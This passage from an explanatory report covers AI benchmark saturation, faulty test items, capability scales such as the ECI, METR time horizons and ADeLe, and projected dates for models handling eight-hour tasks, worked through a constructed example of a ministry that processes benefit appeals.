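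ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold that ARC Prize uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second scaffold that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the text a model keeps in view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher figure and calls the benchmark saturated, but the score with the standard scaffold still left room to improve.

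A test on which every model scores near zero may therefore be solved within a year. In the constructed example, benefit appeals may take longer to solve than either of these tests because software can't easily check the drafts, but the ministry should not count on it.

### Faulty items

A faulty test item can make a model look less able than it is. Pillay reports that in December 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, estimated that around 10% of FrontierMath problems had wrong solutions. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected edition addressed errors in 42% of them.

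Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If all 19 had caused the grader to reject correct answers, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. Some of the errors were probably less serious, so the highest possible score was somewhere between 62% and 100%, but nobody knew that when the early scores came out.

Correcting errors in a test can raise models' scores, as happened with two problems that Epoch AI repaired in January 2026. In one, the grader had marked correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four settings of GPT-5.2 as wrong. In the other, the problem statement contained an error. Epoch AI corrected it and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10%, and two settings of GPT-5.2 then solved it. On a test with 48 unpublished problems, two repairs can raise a score by about four percentage points.

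OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. Its February 2026 audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had test cases that rejected correct repairs. A model that repaired everything correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite the benchmark as a case where scores levelled off because of faults in the test.

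Strong models can help find such errors. According to 量子位, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked each one. The ministry in the constructed example could similarly reopen any appeal on which several good models agree but the official decision differs. It should also recheck a random sample of the drafts marked correct. If it reviews only the failures, it will remove errors that lower the score but miss those that raise it.

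### When no test gives a low enough score

Saturation is a particular problem for developers who argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because they need low scores as evidence and models score near the top of a saturated test. Around the start of 2025, Transformer reported that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

Anthropic had used tests to rule out that earlier models had reached a level of ability that would call for stricter safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the top of those tests. Anthropic then based its judgement on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

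The 16 Anthropic employees surveyed presumably knew the model better than any outsider did, and the survey addressed what Anthropic needed to know more directly than a benchmark score would have. But their employer wanted to release the model, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey as they could a test.

Harder tests would help, but they are becoming very expensive. Suppose testers want 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and have two people complete each one to check the time. This requires 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, seemed expensive at around $100,000. Writing and trying out long tasks also takes months, so models may solve them before the test is ready. METR's task suite already has too few unsolved tasks to set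 a firm upper limit on what the newest models can do.

Some evaluators expect that if progress continues at its present rate, by the middle of 2027 no benchmark built in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. This is believable given how briefly Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 remained useful, but less certain for skills that software cannot check. A test like the research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues may last longer because it has no automatic score to train on, though it is slower and more expensive to mark.

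The three main alternatives to a fixed benchmark each have a drawback. Controlled trials, like the earlier ones in biology and programming, measure the practical effect directly, but they are slow, and participants may be unwilling to work without AI. The ministry in the constructed example could run such a trial more easily because it can assign appeals to its own caseworkers at random.

Expert judgement is quick and cheap, but experts may have different systems in mind, as the OECD's did. Asking a narrow question about one named model avoids this problem, and the people who answer it should have no stake in the model's release. Outside auditors could be given access to a developer's internal results and publish a summary. Pillay quotes Marius Hobbhahn, director of the testing organisation Apollo Research, as saying that for developers "the less issues they find, the better". Hobbhahn also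 notes that finance already requires outside audits. Auditors would make the judgement more trustworthy, but they would still need hard tests, which are in short supply.

None of these methods can give a reassuring result if the model has the capability. A developer may eventually be unable to show that its model is too weak to do harm because the model has become capable enough to do it, and a better test would only confirm this.

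### Problems that nobody has solved

Testers can avoid preparing answers, and most of the risk of leaks, by using problems with no known solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 unsolved ones for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

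GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. A full run costs about $20,000. Astra solved three more problems in separate attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, which brought the total compute cost to over $220,000. It solved one problem in all four attempts but others in only one of three, so a single attempt understates what it can do.

The score also understates mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. First Proof, a project whose second round appeared in June 2026, avoids the need for Lean by using human judges. Nature reports that the project gave four AI systems ten research problems that were not in the training data, and that anonymous specialists judged the answers.

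An unsolved problem may also be one that nobody has seriously tried to solve with AI, in which case the lack of an AI solution is not evidence that models can't solve it. After two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from another Epoch AI collection, Epoch AI tested other models on it in its own scaffold. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and another setting of GPT-5.4 could all solve it at least some of the time.

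Such problems can also run out quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Once a solution is public, later models may be trained on it. Epoch AI therefore plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest, so its set of 68 problems will shrink.

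Unsolved problems have a more basic weakness for most employers, because failing at something no mathematician has managed either does not show that a model is worse than a person at ordinary work. But the ministry in the constructed example could still test a model on questions that have no answers yet. It could have the model draft decisions on new appeals before any caseworker has decided them, lock the drafts away, and mark them once the human decisions are final. No model could have read the answers, and the caseworkers would have had to decide those appeals anyway.

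### Criteria for choosing a test

Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the score a perfect model could get. It is the first thing to look for, but a test with plenty of headroom can still be too expensive to repeat or have answers the model has already seen.

| Criterion | What to look for | The ministry's choice in the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom | The best models fail often, but partial marks show some progress | Ordinary appeals, plus a separate set that each took about three days |
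| Hidden items | No copies online and no access for the developer | Unpublished files, with a contract that forbids training on them |
| Human baseline | Skilled people have done the same items under the same rules | The caseworkers' own decisions, marked blind |
| Renewal plan | A schedule for adding, correcting and retiring items | 60 newly closed appeals each year |
| Cost | The tester can afford to repeat it for each important release | About $6,000 to mark one set of drafts, plus the tokens |

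These criteria can conflict. Hard appeals are easiest to find by picking those on which caseworkers disagreed, but some of these may have no clearly correct answer, and a model would lose marks for a reasonable decision. The ministry should instead choose appeals that took a long time and on which two caseworkers independently reached the same result.

Keeping a test secret makes its errors harder to find because fewer people can check the answers. The secrecy can also be incomplete. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though both groups are small. A tester can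 make the same check only by keeping some items from everyone.

New items protect against leaks, but if they are as easy as the old ones, they leave no more room for scores to rise, as LiveBench's index of 0.99 shows. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. The ministry could add harder appeals once the best models pass 80% of the current hard set.

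The ministry should keep ordinary appeals in the test even after models get nearly all of them right. The staffing plan depends on how well models handle the appeals that arrive, so a near-perfect score on a fair sample of those would give the ministry the information it needs. The hard set helps estimate how much of the remaining work models might later handle.

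## Comparing releases on one scale over several years

FrontierMath Tier 4 separated the best models for only 14 months. The ministry in the constructed example is planning for five years, so it will probably have to replace its test cases at least once. If the best release of 2026 gets half of one set of appeals right and the best release of 2030 gets half of a harder set right, their scores will be equal even though the newer release may be far better. The ministry needs a scale that covers both sets to measure the difference.

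Researchers have compared releases from several years on one scale by linking tests that were run on some of the same models, by measuring how long each task takes people, and by rating what each task demands.

### Linking tests through shared models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each AI model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty. They assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve called the logistic function:

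expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small difference in capability produces a large difference in score.

In an invented example, two tests each have a slope of 1. A model whose capability is 2 units above a test's difficulty scores 88% on that test.

| | Test A (difficulty 0) | Test B (difficulty 2) | Capability |
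|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | Not taken (formula gives 12%) | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model 3 | Not taken (formula gives 98%) | 88% | 4 |

Model 2 links the tests because it has a score on both. Its 88% on test A puts it 2 units above model 1, and its 50% on test B gives test B a difficulty of 2. Model 3's 88% on test B therefore gives it a capability of 4, although it has no score on test A. A later test can extend the scale if at least one model has scores on both that test and an earlier one.

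An error in the link affects every later measurement. Suppose model 2 took test B with a poor scaffold and would have scored 73% with a good one. The true difficulty of test B is then 1, and model 3's capability is 3 instead of 4. This is a realistic danger because many of the scores Ho and colleagues collected from other organisations come from different scaffolds.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced the scores. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. The paper sets them with WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, and gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same method for the ECI, but rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A different zero point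 would change the percentage difference between these scores, so it is meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score. It recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Anyone who quotes an ECI score in a long series should save the date and the full table it came from.

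The method predicts missing scores fairly well. When Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. Some models depart from its predictions in consistent ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

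These predictions apply only to benchmarks already on the scale. The ministry's appeals can't be placed on it until several models have attempted them, and a score of zero does little to show where they belong. With a slope of 1, a model that scores below 5% is at least 2.9 units below the benchmark's difficulty, but the gap could be 4 units or 40. Ho and colleagues suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason: few models do well on them.

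It is also unclear what the capability number measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found that the main factor behind them largely reflected the models' size. A statistical model that treated size separately was better at predicting scores on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ECI uses different benchmarks and models, so this result may not apply to it.

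The ministry can link two of its own sets of appeals by testing the same model on both. It should use an open-weight model, because it can download and keep the weights, whereas developers withdraw models they host. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

Suppose the ministry's open-weight model gets 50% of 60 old appeals right and 12% of 60 new ones, and a release from 2030 gets 50% of the new ones right. If both sets have a slope of 1, the formula predicts the 2030 release would get 88% of the old appeals right. With so few appeals, the uncertainty from chance alone spans roughly 72% to 96%. The ministry could narrow that range by testing several linking models or by keeping some of the old appeals in the new set.

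### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's time horizon, which AISI used for its hacking tasks, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which readers outside AI research can easily understand. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually works several times faster.

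To calculate it, METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ time horizon − log₂ task time)))

This is the same curve as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the human task time in place of difficulty. The log-odds of success therefore fall by the same amount each time the human task time doubles.

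The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. At that length the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the slope multiplied by the number of doublings between the two horizons must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. With a hypothetical slope of 0.6, the horizons are about 2.3 doublings apart, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours.

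The difference matters to the ministry, whose pass mark is 80% on eight-hour appeals. Even if appeals were as hard for models as METR's tasks, a model with this slope would need a 50% horizon of about 40 hours to pass. An official who saw a headline figure of eight hours and assumed the model met the standard would be wrong by a factor of five. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

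For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeeded in two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean would be four hours. The professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them with new employees or freelancers. It notes that someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

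A model can reliably complete some tasks near its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5's estimated horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In METR's results for tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If appeals follow a similar pattern, the ministry could benefit from finding out which kinds a model reliably gets right, even when its average is poor.

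METR published these values in January 2026:

| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not regard them as robust.

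METR has too few long tasks to extend the scale further. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The other 26 times are estimates. When a model solves most of the long tasks, it fails too few of them to show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. The 40-hour horizon in the ministry's example is well beyond what METR's current suite can measure.

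A model's measured time horizon can change even if the model does not. The horizon for o3 is about 110 minutes in the paper that introduced the measure, 94 minutes in METR's comparison table for the original suite, and 121 minutes on the revised suite. All three values fall within the confidence interval. The revision also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Comparing GPT-4 on the old suite with GPT-5 on the new one would therefore attribute some of the effect of changing the tasks to the models.

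The largest difficulty for the ministry is that METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, such as driving and operating a computer, though often with weaker data. Horizons rose similarly, but from different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for appeals were a hundredth of the one for software, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would be about seven minutes for appeals, compared with 12 hours for software.

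METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Both conditions apply to benefit appeals. However, an appeal may be easier for a model than an eight-hour programming task if a caseworker spends most of the day reading a 300-page file, which several people could divide up. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them.

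### Whether equal steps are equal gains

The ECI and the time horizon largely agree on which models are better. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to models that have both a capability estimate and a time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The table compares the formula's results for five models with METR's original values.

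| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR's original value (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |

The formula gives the right order of magnitude but underestimates the horizons of both Claude models and overestimates those of o3 and GPT-5. This fits the evidence that Anthropic has concentrated on software, though the models' settings may also have differed between the two sets of tests. The measured horizon is therefore a better guide than the formula to whether a model can handle a one-hour software task.

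The formula also shows why charts of the same AI progress can look so different. Equal gains in capability multiply the time horizon by the same factor. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Progress that forms a straight line on a chart of the ECI therefore curves steeply upward on a chart of time horizons in hours.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. But the size of each step depends on the curve the researchers assumed between capability and score. With a logistic curve, a rise in score from 50% to 88% and one from 88% to 98% are equal gains in capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the second gain about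 a quarter of the first. Both versions predicted held-out scores about equally well, so researchers cannot tell from the scores which steps are equal.

The choice of curve probably affects small differences more than the overall picture, because many overlapping benchmarks constrain the result. The choice of benchmarks could matter more. Recent benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which developers have also been training models to do. The ECI could therefore rise faster partly because the tests have moved towards the models' strengths.

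The same dispute applies to time horizons. Measured in minutes, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (426 minutes) exceeds Opus 4.5's entire time horizon (293 minutes). Measured in doublings, the gain is 1.3, compared with 6.4 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The argument for using minutes is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much.

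The argument for counting in doublings is that the time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder. A caseworker might need one minute to check a date of birth and a 40-hour week to resolve conflicting medical evidence, but few people would say that someone who can do both has 2,400 times the ability of someone who can do only the first. Doublings therefore seem better for comparing ability, while minutes are closer to what an employer would pay for. Neither unit measures how much more useful a release would be for appeals.

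The dispute affects claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, or that one release was a bigger advance than another. The ministry should not base its staffing plan on such a claim unless its own tests show the same result. The dispute does not affect which of two models ranks higher, because stretching the scale keeps them in the same order. It also does not affect a pass mark of 80% on real appeals, which means the same thing under any of these units.

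### Profiles instead of one number

A model can have a high average and still fail appeals because of one weak skill. Epoch AI partly addresses this problem with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, it does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. None of the three indices covers legal or administrative work.

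*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates the demands of each question on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. The scales include reading comprehension, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and knowledge of applied subjects such as law. Written descriptions and examples define the levels. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of five people.

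A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding in any other respect. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its average score below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

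Suppose a release has abilities of 5 in reading, 5 in legal knowledge and 2.5 in identifying relevant evidence, and an appeal demands level 4 in all three. The release's average ability, 4.2, is above the level demanded, but it will probably fail because it picks the wrong evidence. The ministry can also see from the profile what to look for in the next release.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well the ratings predict success. For each of 15 models, they trained a small program to estimate from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

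| Questions to be predicted | Program using ADeLe ratings | Language model fine-tuned on the questions' text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| Questions from new tasks | 81% | 79% |

The program using the ratings achieved 75% on entirely new benchmarks, which is the most relevant figure for appeals. Given one question the model answered correctly and one it failed, the program would wrongly give the failed question the higher chance of being answered correctly a quarter of the time. That could help the ministry sort appeals into more and less promising groups, but not decide which drafts to trust. A model's average score can't help with either task, because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly.

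The ADeLe Team also used the method to compare the abilities 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with the abilities their questions require. By its criteria, nine measured none of the intended abilities, including one built from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The ministry should therefore not assume that a high score on a "legal reasoning" test is evidence of how well a model would handle appeals.

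The ADeLe Team objects to the ECI mainly because each model's score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the calculation. Scales defined in writing avoid this, so a model tested in 2026 could keep the same profile in 2030. They do not settle the dispute about units, though, because the gap between levels 2 and 3 may differ from the gap between levels 3 and 4. The ratings could also drift if the ministry had to replace GPT-4o with another model.

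ADeLe's first version is already old, because the newest models in the study are o1 and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Its questions are text only, few require a model to act over many steps, and only about 300 test reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since, and is asking other researchers to help build new versions.

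A four-axis version of the ECI, published in 2026, covers newer models and gives each one four ability scores. It also adds nine groups of people to the scale as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The results describe the best models at the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Best models compared with people | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults but below experts | Four of the ten runs put them below average adults |
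| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group | The tests reward broad recall more than scientific work |
| Long tasks with tools | About level with skilled generalists | Very few measurements of people |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown | No frontier model has taken the tests that mainly define this axis |

The four axes predicted hidden scores much better than a single axis did, so they capture real differences. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the calculation at first produced different axes. To get consistent axes, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. The second assumption is weak enough for the scores to override, but where there are few scores, it could hide the losses in skill that new releases sometimes bring.

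This version also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. Suppose a task needs two skills equally, and a model is 3 units above the required level in one and 1 unit below it in the other. If the units add up, the predicted success rate is 88%. If the model must succeed at both parts separately, the rate is 95% × 27%, or about 26%. The researchers tried a version of the second kind, but the calculation did not converge. An appeal is probably closer to the second case, since excellent knowledge of the law cannot make up for relying on the wrong medical report.

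### Matching the scale to the question

| The ministry's question | Best available scale | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Is a new release generally stronger than the one tested in 2026? | ECI | Take both scores from the same edition of the table |
| How long a software task can a model handle? | METR's time horizon | Check the success rate and the suite version, and treat values above 16 hours as unreliable |
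| Which skill is likely to make a model fail? | A profile such as ADeLe's | Someone must first profile the current model |
| Can the model draft correct decisions on appeals? | The ministry's own marked appeals | Link old and new sets through shared models and appeals |

The ministry can use the public scales to help choose which releases to test on appeals. It should keep the result of every attempt at every appeal, along with the draft and the markers' comments, not just the yearly averages. Ho and colleagues had to work with average scores because many benchmarks do not publish results for individual questions. With the full records, the ministry could apply a better scale to its old results if someone develops one before 2030.

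## Projecting the trend and dating the next test

A scale that covers several years shows how fast the best models are improving as well as which release is ahead. The ministry in the constructed example can use that rate to estimate how long "no current model can draft eight-hour appeals to our standard" will stay true. It needs today's best time horizon, the horizon the job requires, and the doubling time, which is how long the best models take to double their horizon.

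expected lifetime = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / best horizon today)

If the best horizon is one hour and the job requires four, the horizon has to double twice. At a doubling time of four months, the claim should last about eight months. With the ECI, the ministry would divide the points still needed by the points gained per year. Both estimates depend heavily on which published rate the ministry uses.

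### Published rates of progress

| Series | Period | Published rate | Doublings of the horizon per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original paper | From 2019 | Doubles about every 7 months | 1.7 |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2019 | Doubles every 196 days | 1.9 |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | Doubles every 131 days | 2.8 |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | Doubles every 89 days | 4.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models to late 2025 | 0.55 capability units a year | 2.9 |
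| ECI | April 2024 to December 2025 | About 15 points a year | 3.0 |
| ECI | September 2024 to September 2026 | About 14 points a year | 2.8 |

METR's rates are for the 50% horizon. The ECI rows assume five points per doubling, the ratio that held when Epoch AI launched the index. Ho and colleagues put their doubling time at around five months in the text and about four in a footnote, and their formula gives 4.1 months.

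Most of the spread in projections comes from the trend line's start date. A line drawn from 2019 averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggested in 2025 that progress may have sped up in 2024. *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

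A later start date describes current conditions better but leaves fewer models to estimate the trend from, and the newest ones have the widest margins of error. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. The 89-day figure is probably a little too low, because METR calculated it before the March correction that lowered recent horizons.

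The measured rate of progress also depends on the length of the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A rate measured while the best models were crossing this range would overstate later progress. But this cannot explain all of the recent speed, because the best 50% horizon rose from about one hour to about 12 between February 2025 and February 2026, entirely above this range.

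According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates over the whole series, but they can diverge for a while. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The ministry should start from the 80% horizon because its pass mark is 80%.

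### Dating eight-hour casework

The best 80% horizon on 8 May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Eight hours is 2.58 times as long, so reaching it would take 1.37 doublings.

| Doubling time | Projected date for an 80% horizon of eight hours |
|---|---|
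| 89 days | Early September 2026 |
| 4 months | Late October 2026 |
| 7 months | Late February 2027 |

These dates are less exact than they look. METR tested the model in March and published the result in May, so counting from the test would make every date about two months earlier. The starting value is also uncertain. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model an 80% horizon of four hours, which would move the four-month projection to early September. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the best published value was 1.5 hours. Starting from that value, the same calculation gives February 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months and September 2027 if it doubles every seven, so one new model made the projected dates three to seven months earlier.

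A much larger assumption is that benefit appeals are as hard for models as software tasks of the same length, although time horizons differ widely between kinds of work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways METR's tasks differ from real work, most of which METR's researchers had already acknowledged. Software can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalize a mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since the tasks measure something that has improved enormously, but an appeal differs from them on nearly every point in his list.

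The ministry can put this assumption into the formula. If models' horizon for appeals is a tenth of their horizon for software, they need 3.3 more doublings to reach eight-hour appeals than to reach eight-hour software tasks. If it is a hundredth, they need 6.6 more.

| Horizon for appeals compared with software | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The same | October 2026 | February 2027 |
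| One-tenth | December 2027 | February 2029 |
| One-hundredth | January 2029 | January 2031 |

The projected dates span more than four years, so the ministry cannot use them to set a hiring target for a particular year. But they all fall within a five-year plan that starts in late 2026. To assume that models will still be failing when the plan ends, the ministry would need a reason to expect either a marked slowdown or a gap of more than a hundredfold between software and appeals.

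The ministry's own test gives a better starting point because it used real appeals. In the constructed example, Model A got 9 of 60 right with the larger token budget. With the previous section's hypothetical slope of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). Going from 15% to 80% adds 3.1 to the log-odds, which takes 5.2 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months from September 2026, models would pass in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, they would pass in autumn 2029. Chance error from the sample of 60 appeals is enough by itself to spread the earlier date across most of 2028. Once the ministry has tested several releases, it can replace the borrowed slope and doubling time with its own.

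### Why forecasters gave later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. For superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, the median year was 2028, and for the public it was 2037.

For the best horizon to reach eight hours only at the end of 2030, its doubling time would have to be more than three years. That is far slower than any published rate, and it fits poorly with the same experts' short-term forecast. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

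The two answers are consistent if experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. They may also have allowed for the possibility that METR would run out of tasks that could show an eight-hour horizon. Or the two medians may not describe any one person's view, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. The survey closed on 11 May, so most panellists had probably answered before METR published the Mythos Preview result. That result nearly reached the experts' end-of-2026 figure more than seven months before the end of the year.

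For this narrow question about METR's tasks, the trend seems a better guide than the 2030 median. Panellists who think benchmark tasks are easier than real work could be right and still be too pessimistic about the benchmark.

### Measurements since May

The projected date in late October has passed. METR's next major update came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker where work requires judgement. In one task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is probably closer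 to weighing the grounds of an appeal than debugging a program is. The ministry should treat the eight-hour mark as a projection until it has an 80% value for a named model on a stated version of METR's suite.

Indirect estimates suggest that the projection was fairly close. Naam compares the horizons that other people infer from the ECI with figures from inside two AI companies, and his ratios imply that the inferred 80% horizon is roughly six to nine hours. But these estimates assume that the old relationship between the ECI and the horizon still holds, so they cannot confirm that it does.

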